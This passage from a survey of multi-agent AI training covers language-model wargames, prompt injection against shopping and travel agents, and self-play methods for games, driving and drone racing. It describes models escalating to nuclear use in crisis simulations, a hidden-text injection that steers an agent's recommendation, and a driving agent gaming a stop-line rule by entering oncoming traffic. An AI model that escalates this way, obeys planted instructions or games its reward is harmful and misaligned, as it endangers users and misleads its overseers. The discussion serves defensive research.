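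Deadlines also change the incentives. A player who is behind on the last turn will probably lose by holding back, and the opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The game counts a narrow defeat and a nuclear exchange both as losses, but in a real crisis the narrow defeat is far better, and the other side can still respond the next day.

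### Allies that can only watch

Other countries appear in Payne's scenarios, but no model plays them. In the alliance scenario, three allies watch for signs of weakness, and four regional partners may side with the rival if the leader backs down. In two other scenarios, regional and global powers watch to see whether a rising state can displace the leading one. These countries can't offer to mediate or refuse to let an ally use their bases, and no rule makes allies leave after a concession or stay after a show of force.

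Allies still affect the game, because the models read about them. Every mention of them gives the leader a reason to stand firm, and the models repeated those reasons when they explained their moves. Real allies may want the leader to back down. If the text said that an ally would leave the alliance after any first use of nuclear weapons, a model might well choose differently. If another model played that ally, the leader would also have to persuade it and judge whether its threat to leave was serious. Payne suggests alliance politics and crises with several parties as subjects for future work.

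### The dispute over why models escalate

A similar crisis can end peacefully. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one state, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

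League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in two main ways, since his models had goals set by the game and chose from a menu. The four possible combinations are:

| | Model picks from a menu | Model writes its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Game sets the goal | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games | Third version: nuclear use |
| Model sets its own goal | Not tested | First two versions: no war |

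The right-hand column suggests that the goal matters, because the models wrote their own moves in all three versions. It doesn't show whether a menu also makes escalation more likely. League and Dawson propose filling in the whole table with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario. They think this should come before other studies of AI in wargames, because if the game causes the escalation, earlier results reflect the games more than the models.

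Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are unlikely to appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation but don't test it.

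Training text and the game itself could both contribute to how models behave in these crises. Training text alone can't explain League and Dawson's result, because giving Red a goal doesn't change what the model was trained on. The game can't explain everything either, since Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same rules. A model ordered to settle a dispute on its own terms still has to choose how, and its training text may affect whether it tries a threat or an offer first. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model extra training on how past crises ended peacefully, then comparing its play with an unchanged copy's in the same game.

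A model may also be following a story from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, including their leaders' personalities. He argues that models just copying the Cold War should have behaved alike and avoided nuclear war, and his did neither. That is a good argument against simple copying, but fiction and strategy papers contain many Cold War crises that ended badly, and different models could draw on different ones.

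### Eight nations run by one model

Adding countries to a game doesn't necessarily reduce escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations, each played by a language model, for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. It could choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade agreements, disarmament, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another language model then summarised the consequences for everyone.

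The researchers gave each action a score for how far it escalated the conflict:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping things as they are | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores, so it takes 14 peaceful actions to cancel out one violent one. The researchers then averaged the scores of all eight nations. A nuclear strike by one nation adds only 7.5 to this average, so the average can be moderate even when a nation has used nuclear weapons.

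Five models from 2023 each played three scenarios, with ten runs per scenario. Even with no attack before the game, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario, and military capacity grew in every scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat rarely used them.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was trained on text but not further trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4's further training probably accounts for much of the difference between the two models, which is some evidence that escalation depends on a model's training as well as on the game it plays.

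The additional countries gave the models more options, not all of them peaceful. In one case, GPT-3.5, playing Red, planned to cooperate with Orange and Green on defence and to launch a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had just acquired nuclear weapons. This plan would be impossible in a two-state game, which has no third country to cooperate with.

These simulations can't show whether eight nations escalate more or less than two, because Rivera and colleagues didn't run a two-nation version. They also gave the nations goals that sometimes conflicted, such as changing the world order and preserving it. These conflicts fit League and Dawson's explanation, and Rivera and colleagues say they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

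In each simulation, the same model also ran all eight nations. The nations had different histories and aims, but a habit of the model could appear in all of them at once. If a model tends to treat a neighbour's rearmament as a threat, one arms purchase can set off eight rounds of rearmament. A mixture of models might include some that don't react this way. The choice of model matters in Payne's games, where two copies of Claude finished in seven turns and two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40, although in different scenarios.

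### Comparisons with human players

Comparing the models with human players helps check whether the models' choices are unusual. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, divided into 21 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team of advisers.

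The game has two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The models tended to escalate more than the experts on the first move, which sets the rules for opening fire. There was no clear pattern on the second move.

The teams' instructions listed the president's three priorities in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels with these priorities than without them. GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire, but not more likely to shoot. This resembles the effect of Red's objective in League and Dawson's game, even though one of the president's priorities was to avoid escalation.

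The simulated advisers made short statements and mostly agreed, even when the instructions called for discussion. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the team's choices. So a simulated team of six may contain only one point of view, just as eight simulated nations may share one set of habits. Lamparth and colleagues used 2023 models and expected later ones to produce better discussions.

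The researchers chose China's response at random, so a team's first move had no effect on whether China tried to escalate or kept to the status quo. The comparison between people and models is fair because both faced the same situation. But the game measures the advice they give in a fixed situation, not how well they would deal with an opponent who reacts.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which people and a model reacted to each other. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, in the Arctic. NATO acted together only if a majority agreed within half an hour, but individual countries could act alone.

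The model looked for ways to divide its opponents. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some of the attachés then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public. A game against a single opponent wouldn't have created that disagreement. The model also made mistakes in dealing with individual countries, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

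It never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real government, but its instructions included a penalty for escalation, which was the average of three risks:

penalty = (NATO retaliation + Chinese disapproval + unrest at home) / 3

The absence of threats is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do without the penalty. It fits the view that the aims in a model's instructions strongly affect how far it escalates, but this was one game with an old model.

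China appears only in that formula. If the risk of Chinese disapproval rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty rises by 0.2. A real Chinese government could also offer to mediate, buy the oil that Russia had stopped selling to others, or demand something in return for its support. The experts also noted that the model's Russia always carried out its plans smoothly, without the shortages, supply problems and poor communication that often hamper Russian operations.

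### The conversation as a two-party setting

Training for conversation resembles a two-player game in which the players mostly cooperate. A user asks for something and the model replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible replies, and a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model then trains to get a high predicted score. A common version of the method maximises

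E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and r is the predicted score. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model as it was before this stage. D, the same measure of difference that kept Diplodocus close to human play, keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier training, and β sets how strongly. Both of the suspected influences from training on the crisis games appear in this formula. The text that Panda and Reddie worry about shaped π₀, and the raters' preferences that Payne discusses shape r.

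Third parties affect the score only if the raters care about them. A rater may mark down a reply that helps a user cheat a neighbour, so the model can learn to consider people outside the conversation. But the neighbour never writes anything in an ordinary two-party conversation, so the model gets no practice in dealing with such people directly.

Training has become broader than this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of recent agents' skill to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The models learn to plan and use tools in real digital environments. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats.

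An agent usually encounters text from third parties in the results of its own actions, such as when it opens a web page or file that neither the user nor the developer wrote. If nobody in training wrote such pages to mislead the agent, it earned the same reward for believing every page as for checking it. Training with tools therefore helps only if it includes third parties who have reasons to deceive.

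### Instructions from someone else

Unlike the duelling agent, which had no input for a second rival, a language model can read a stranger's words, but it is hard to decide how much authority they have. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best printer for under $200. One seller has put a sentence on its page, in white letters on a white background, telling shopping agents to recommend its printer and ignore the reviews. The user can't see the sentence, but the agent reads it along with the price.

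The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool output as one long sequence. Markers separate them, but the model has to learn what those markers mean for its behaviour. If every instruction in training came from the user or the developer, "follow the instructions in the text" and "follow the instructions of the people I work for" led to the same replies and earned the same reward. The two rules first differ when the model reads the seller's page. Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent had the same ambiguity, because its partner had always been right.

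In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an outsider writes text that gets a model to follow the outsider's instructions. Developers can train against it by planting instructions in web pages and emails and rewarding the model for sticking to the user's task.

A rule to ignore every instruction outside the user's messages wouldn't work, though. A user may ask the agent to install a program by following an online guide. The agent then has to follow the guide's instructions, but only those that serve the installation. If the guide also includes an instruction to send the user's saved passwords to an unfamiliar address, the agent should stop. The agent can't tell from the markers alone what the user has authorised, because that depends on the task.

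Tests of prompt injection usually give an agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it has to read. They need to measure both how often the agent obeys the planted instruction and how often it finishes the user's task, because an agent that refuses to do anything would resist every attack. Suppose one agent resists all 100 planted instructions but finishes only 20 of 100 tasks, while another obeys five of the 100 instructions and finishes 90 tasks. The second may be the better choice if the worst an attack can do is leave the user with a poor printer, but not if the agent can transfer money.

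Low success rates also add up over many pages. If each hostile page independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an agent that reads 200 of them has an 87% chance of falling for at least one. Attackers can also keep rewriting their text until something works. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist one ring attack and then lost to others. A test with a fixed list of attacks therefore overstates the security of an agent that will face people who can adapt.

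Since no training is likely to stop every attack, limits outside the model are useful too. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a model can require approval before the agent acts. A shopping agent might be free to compare printers but need the user's consent to pay a new seller. The seller's hidden sentence could still distort the recommendation, but it couldn't trigger a payment without that consent.

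### Sellers and other companies' agents

A third party, such as a seller, can cause trouble just by bargaining, without hiding any instructions. An assistant's goals usually match the user's, so a model can do well in training by being agreeable to whoever it is talking to. In a negotiation, being agreeable to the seller can cost the user money. Anthropic suspected that a similar habit led to many of the bad deals at its office shop.

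Another company's agent can also change its approach as the conversation goes on, and may pass along text from someone else. Suppose a travel agency's agent reads a page with a planted instruction and repeats the instruction in a message to an airline's agent. The airline's agent has never seen the page and may trust the agency as a regular business partner. It would need to judge the request itself as well as who sent it.

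Reid and colleagues sort such situations by how much control the agents' owners share:

| Setting | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's agents process a claim | The organisation itself |
| Several organisations agree on rules | Companies' agents trade in a shared marketplace | The members together, under those rules |
| No central authority | An agent deals with unknown agents on the open internet | Often nobody alone; it may take public infrastructure or collective action |

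Agents become harder to test as their use expands from one company to a marketplace and then to the open internet. An insurer can run all of its own agents together before it uses them. A company that joins a marketplace can test its own agent but can't inspect or retrain the others, and some of its partners may profit from its mistakes. On the open internet, the company doesn't know which agents to prepare for. An agent that passed every test inside one company could still fail when it deals with outsiders.

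Researchers can study some of this in advance in simulated markets such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, where agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. A market with several sellers can reveal habits that a conversation with one seller would hide. Suppose a buyer's agent always accepts the first offer within its budget. With one seller who makes one offer, this looks the same as choosing the best offer. But if five sellers quote prices at random between $100 and $200, and the budget is $200, the first offer averages $150 while the lowest of the five averages about $117. The agent overpays by about $33 on average, and sellers have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

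Adding sellers makes a market test more demanding, but the sellers' honesty also matters. For example, the two models that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's promise about prices in Vending-Bench Arena would have looked fine in a market where every seller kept its promises. The test should therefore include both honest and dishonest sellers, without telling the buyer's agent in advance which are which.

If most agents in a market run on the same model, they may make the same mistake at once. Suppose a seller plants text that fools 1% of shopping agents on average. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of being fooled, about ten will be. But if the text exploits a weakness that only one model has, and all 1,000 agents use that model, it could fool all of them. Reid and colleagues include population-wide failures among the risks of open environments. A test with a single agent can't measure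 these failures, and the Concordia contest, which places language-model agents among unfamiliar ones, covers only part of the problem.

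## Training with more partners, more tasks and more kinds of world

Most of the failures described so far come from something missing in training, so the obvious remedy is to add it. Researchers have varied the other agents, varied the world as well, and generated new tasks throughout training. Measuring how much an agent gains requires testing it on some opponents, maps or tasks that it did not see in training.

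### A league of drone racers

A league is a pool of opponents for a learning agent, usually its own past versions plus agents trained differently. DeepMind's AlphaStar made leagues famous in StarCraft II, and Heron's Falco trained in one for the AlphaDogfight Trials. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues used a league to train small drones that race four at a time through a course of gates.

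Three quarters of the time, the learner's opponents came from its own past. Out of K saved versions, numbered from oldest to newest, the program picked version k with probability

P(k) = k^0.9 / (1^0.9 + 2^0.9 + … + K^0.9)

With 55 saved versions, the learner faced the newest about 37 times as often as the oldest, so it mostly raced against strong opponents but still got some practice against weak ones. The rest of the time, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20. Four of these had trained alone, purely for speed, and ignored other drones. The other 16 were versions of four drones that had trained together.

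The researchers then ran 64,000 simulated races that mixed drones from several training methods. Drones that had trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds a lap, but crashed out of most races. Drones that had trained only against past versions of themselves averaged 5.06 seconds and got through about 80% of the race distance. League drones averaged 4.96 seconds and crashed least, but they had an advantage because two of the methods in the test had also supplied opponents for the league.

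Like Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag players, the drones that learned side by side did well together but worse with partners they hadn't trained with. Together they almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line around the track. When each drone raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the distance.

League drones also raced real drones flown by Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, although no human had taken part in their training. In five one-on-one races, the league drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three league drones, Schaepper averaged 58% of the distance and the league drones averaged 92%. But the league drones received every racer's position and speed from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper had only the view from a drone's camera. Schaepper was also usually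 behind, so the league drones seldom had to react to a human right in front of them.

### Other-play

A varied league helps less when the agents have to cooperate, because a competent partner can still follow a different convention. MacQueen and Wright's miniature version of the card game Hanabi has two equally good ways to signal a hand. Some of their 30 self-play runs settled on one signal and some on the other, and players from runs with different signals misunderstood each other.

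*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game that has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together through self-play settles on one of the nine, since they can agree on any of them. Two agents from separate training runs will probably pull different levers and score nothing.

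Other-play trains the agent with a partner whose view of the game has been scrambled. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

max E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the pair's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. The nine levers are interchangeable, so relabelling shuffles them, and a pair that aims for one of them matches only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever pays a different amount, so no relabelling can move it. Pulling it always earns 0.9, and two strangers who both reason this way will meet there.

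Hanabi's colours are interchangeable in the same way. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, and then paired agents from different runs:

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
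| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play that also learns to predict its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The failure in the first row is remarkable because the agents play almost perfectly with their own partners. Other-play fixed much of the problem with almost no downside. So did adding a task, predicting whether each card was playable, which made agents rely more on the literal meaning of hints.

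Twenty people from a board game club then averaged 15.75 points playing with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That is encouraging, though they still ran out of lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent.

The method depends on someone listing the game's symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that those symmetries make arbitrary. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't remove that convention, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour it names.

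### Fictitious co-play

An agent can also learn to follow several conventions if its training partners use them. Much of the research on this uses a simulation of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse with a stand-in for a human.

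Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple solution called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. Then they froze all 96 saved versions and trained a new agent to work with them. Agents trained separately learned different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and including the unfinished versions gave the new agent partners of different skill.

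Training with the unfinished partners greatly improved the agent's results. The agent and a human stand-in it hadn't trained with delivered 10.6 dishes a game, compared with 4.7 when the researchers left the unfinished partners out of training. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In games with 114 people, the agent scored higher than agents trained by three other methods, one of which used a model of human players as a training partner. People also preferred it as a partner.

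The pool of training partners still limits what the agent can handle. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human cook who dislikes onions. Onion soup is more efficient in that kitchen, so every agent in the pool makes it. When the human starts a tomato soup instead, the agent trained with that pool spoils it. Adding agents trained from other random seeds wouldn't help, since they would learn to make onion soup too.

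Researchers can also train partners specifically to differ from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to follow conventions that work badly with one another, then trained an agent to handle all of them. This agent was the only one in the study whose human partners scored higher than people paired with an expert human. Plain self-play found a convention that suited only about half of the situations that needed a particular one.

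### Partners with slow reactions

The newest partner pools are designed to copy human limits. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026), Simmons, De Ath and Everson split the controls of a simulated moon lander between two players. One fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

Forty-five partners were trained to play with reactions delayed by 140 to 190 milliseconds, a required pause between actions and no ability to perceive small changes in speed or tilt. Each has a different combination of delays and perceptual limits. In solo play, these partners behaved more like 20 human beginners than unrestricted agents did. For example, they pressed the side thrusters 1.6 times a second, compared with 0.9 for the people and 6.1 for the unrestricted agents.

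The researchers then trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner and tested each agent with new partners of every kind:

| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| A population that trains against itself | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learns at the same time | 242.7 | 222.7 |

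Agents from the population and from fictitious co-play did worse with the other kinds of partner, so their performance depended partly on how their training partners had been made. Agents trained with limited partners did better with the other kinds.

Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty explains part of this result. Limited partners are the hardest for every agent to work with, so agents that trained with them could only move on to easier partners, while the rest had to move on to harder ones. Leaving limited partners out of the right-hand column shrinks the drop from 48 points to about 22 for fictitious co-play, and from 35 to about 10 for the population. When the researchers compared agents with the same partners, training with limited partners worked only about as well as those two methods.

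The result that matters most is still missing. A study with 100 people will test whether the ranking holds with human partners.

### Choosing worlds by regret

The methods so far change who is in the world but leave the world alone. A generator can change the map, the starting supplies or the rules, but most random worlds are either too easy or impossible, and an agent learns little from either. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing worlds by regret, which is how much better the agent could have done. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners: a designer that builds worlds, a protagonist that is the agent they want to train, and an antagonist that shows what was possible. For a world θ,

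regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

where U is the score.

Take the agent with three targets to destroy, and suppose the designer can set the number of missiles. The protagonist has learned to fire from long range, and the antagonist has learned to close in first. Counting only the targets destroyed, the averages are:

| Missiles | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
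| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In one training step, the designer proposes a world, both agents play it several times, and the program calculates the regret. It then updates the protagonist to lower the regret, and the antagonist and designer to raise it. Here the designer would learn to supply four missiles. Once the protagonist learns to close in when missiles are short, the regret with four missiles falls and the designer proposes other worlds. A designer trained only to make the protagonist fail would supply no missiles, and that world would be useless for training.

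The antagonist only approximates the best possible player. If it had also learned to fire early, regret would be zero everywhere and the designer would never find the shortage.

Dennis and colleagues trained agents in generated mazes and tested them in mazes that people had drawn. Agents trained with their method, PAIRED, did better than agents trained in random or deliberately hostile mazes. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* applies a related idea to traffic, with a teacher that looks for situations it can handle but the student can't. The resulting drivers collided much less, including in kinds of situations that the researchers had held out of training.

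An agent's weakness may appear only against a particular opponent in a particular place. It might beat a sniper in a maze and a charging attacker in an open field, but lose to a sniper in the open. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) built *MAESTRO* to find such combinations. It saves the agent's past versions as opponents and, for each one, keeps a list of the worlds where the agent's regret was highest. It then picks the opponent and world together. In tests on laser tag and car racing, using maps held out of training and opponents trained by other methods, it did better than methods that vary only the opponent or only the world.

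*MAESTRO* works only for two-player zero-sum games, however, so even a curriculum over worlds and opponents together can leave out the third party.

### Hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA

Open-ended training removes the fixed list of challenges. An early example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in randomly arranged rooms with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers responded by riding on top of a box to reach the shelter, which the designers hadn't expected. Each new tactic gave the other team a new problem, so the game kept getting harder although the rules never changed.

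The researchers also gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks, such as counting objects and building from a plan. After further training on each task, these agents did better than agents trained from scratch on some tasks but not all, and the gains were modest. The agents had learned clever tactics, but much of their skill was specific to hide-and-seek.

DeepMind's XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), varied the map, the goals and the other players together. A goal might be to stand near a purple ball or to keep a rival out of sight. The final agents had practised about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind held out other generated tasks for testing, along with a set of hand-made games that included hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in every generated test task except a few that people couldn't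 do either. That is a low bar, though, and in unfamiliar games the agents often just experimented until something worked.

Its successor, AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), has a memory that carries over between attempts at the same task. Training kept giving AdA new tasks, so it had to learn how to discover each task's hidden rules. On hand-made tasks it had not seen in training, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players. An agent needs this kind of fast adaptation when it meets a newcomer, but AdA gets several attempts at each task, and a first encounter may allow only one.

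Later agents start from a language model. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) can play commercial video games it wasn't trained on and follow instructions in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates from a description. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by self-play on a very simple version of poker, and its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests each rose by more than 8%. The model already knew some mathematics, so the game probably strengthened habits such as working through cases. These tests don't measure how well the model would deal with a third player.

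In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) test an agent on a new task with unfamiliar teammates and opponents at the same time, and the number of each can also change. The agent looks up how similar players behaved in the past and adjusts its network to suit. It beat earlier methods in three sets of games.

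### Gigaflow's self-taught drivers

Driving provides the best evidence that self-play can be enough. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent at Apple without examples of human driving. The same network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, Gigaflow. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. At the researchers' figure of less than $5 per million kilometres, the training cost under $8,000.

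The researchers tested the agent on three benchmarks without any further training, and it beat the best specialist program on each. CARLA uses hand-designed incidents, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, begin from recordings of real traffic. In Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the agent could have avoided only five. In most of the others, another car swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision.

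The real-world maps and the other cars' behaviour were new to the agent, although it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. But no human was reacting to it, because the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. In Waymax, they do this along paths that people once drove. In a separate simulation, the agent averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but all the other drivers were copies of it with settings that put safety first.

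### Where Gigaflow's variety came from

Gigaflow trained its agents only with copies of themselves, but the copies varied widely. They shared a network but had different settings, so one might be a truck and another a bicycle. The program also drew random weights for each driver's rewards, so some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent received its own settings but not the others', so it couldn't rely on an approaching car to stop. Up to 150 agents shared a map, each with its own destination, and the simulator stretched, skewed and flipped the maps.

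Gigaflow's training is close to fictitious co-play with a vast number of partners, all from one network. Its drivers share the road with many others whose goals partly conflict with theirs, so third parties were present throughout training. One-on-one Generals.io, by contrast, has two players with exactly opposite goals and the same starting pieces.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't test which of these ingredients mattered most, but Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide a clue in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They are working towards a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, and gave each simulated car slightly different steering and acceleration, which the agent couldn't observe. Without that variation, their agents made no real progress in CARLA, another simulator where cars handle differently.

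Even with it, their agents scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They trained for 57 or 630 simulated years, depending on the network, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Their networks were also a tenth of the size, and they had not trained on CARLA's maps. So the recipe doesn't work equally well at every scale.

Some of the failures come from the simulator's rules. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the incoming lane. The agent learned to drive around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane.

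Other problems come from the agent driving among copies of itself. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where the side-road car should give way. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had their own way of deciding who goes first, much like the self-play agents in Hanabi, and a human on the main road wouldn't know it. In CARLA, the agent sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming, and both cars stopped and stayed there.

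*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards its agents for driving the way a model of human drivers would. Diplodocus used the same idea in Diplomacy.

Newer simulators add variety that Gigaflow lacked. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and that all its agents moved by the same physics. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, kinds of destination and ways of moving. *Pictura* (2026) notes another gap, that self-play drivers usually train on exact data about everything around them, which few if any on-board sensors can supply.

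### Two drones and an erratic rival

Even two agents can produce some variety by competing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones to race each other, mainly by rewarding them for passing gates and finishing laps first. They compared this with the usual method, in which one drone trains alone and earns a reward for every bit of progress towards the next gate.

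On tracks without obstacles, training alone and training against a rival both produced fast drones. On tracks with obstacles, only the drones trained against a rival finished. The drone that trained alone failed because going around an obstacle means briefly moving away from the gate, which its reward penalized. The reward explains part of the difference, but a drone that trained alone with nearly the same reward as the competitive drones also failed on the harder obstacle track, with no rival to push it into trying other routes.

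The competitive drones also transferred better to real hardware. Their average speed on hardware differed from their speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the drone that trained alone, and they crashed less. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a changing opponent has the same effect as randomising the simulator, but they leave this to future work.

A weak opponent can still expose a gap in an agent's training, even without trying to exploit the agent. One drone, trained with a different reward, flew badly on real hardware and lost to every other opponent, but it drew with the competitive drone all three times. Twice the competitive drone had a clear lead and then crashed, apparently because the other drone's odd flying put it in situations it had never practised.

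### Costs and boundaries

Training for many partners can make an agent somewhat worse with the best ones. In the lever game, the policy that works with strangers earns 0.9, while a pair that trained together earns 1. The measured losses are mostly small. Other-play lowered Hanabi scores with familiar partners by less than a tenth of a point, and league drones were 0.03 seconds a lap slower than those that trained alone. Gigaflow's general driver beat the specialists. But the reckless solo drones took the most first places in the mixed races, so narrower training may be better if only winning counts and crashes carry no penalty.

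Learning also becomes less stable when other agents learn at the same time, because a move that worked before can fail once an opponent changes. In Pasumarti and colleagues' experiments, rewards rose smoothly for a drone that trained alone, while two competing drones took turns pulling ahead, although all three of their runs ended well. Most of the methods here manage this instability by limiting how much changes at once. Fictitious co-play freezes the partners. Geles and colleagues made the other drones invisible and impossible to hit at first, so the learner could master flying before it had to deal with them.

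Agents still have difficulty with more players than they trained with, even when their network accepts any number. League drones completed about 90% of the race with four on the track, as in training, but only 56% with eight, even though the extra drones were the same kind of racer with the same aim. No other method did better with eight.

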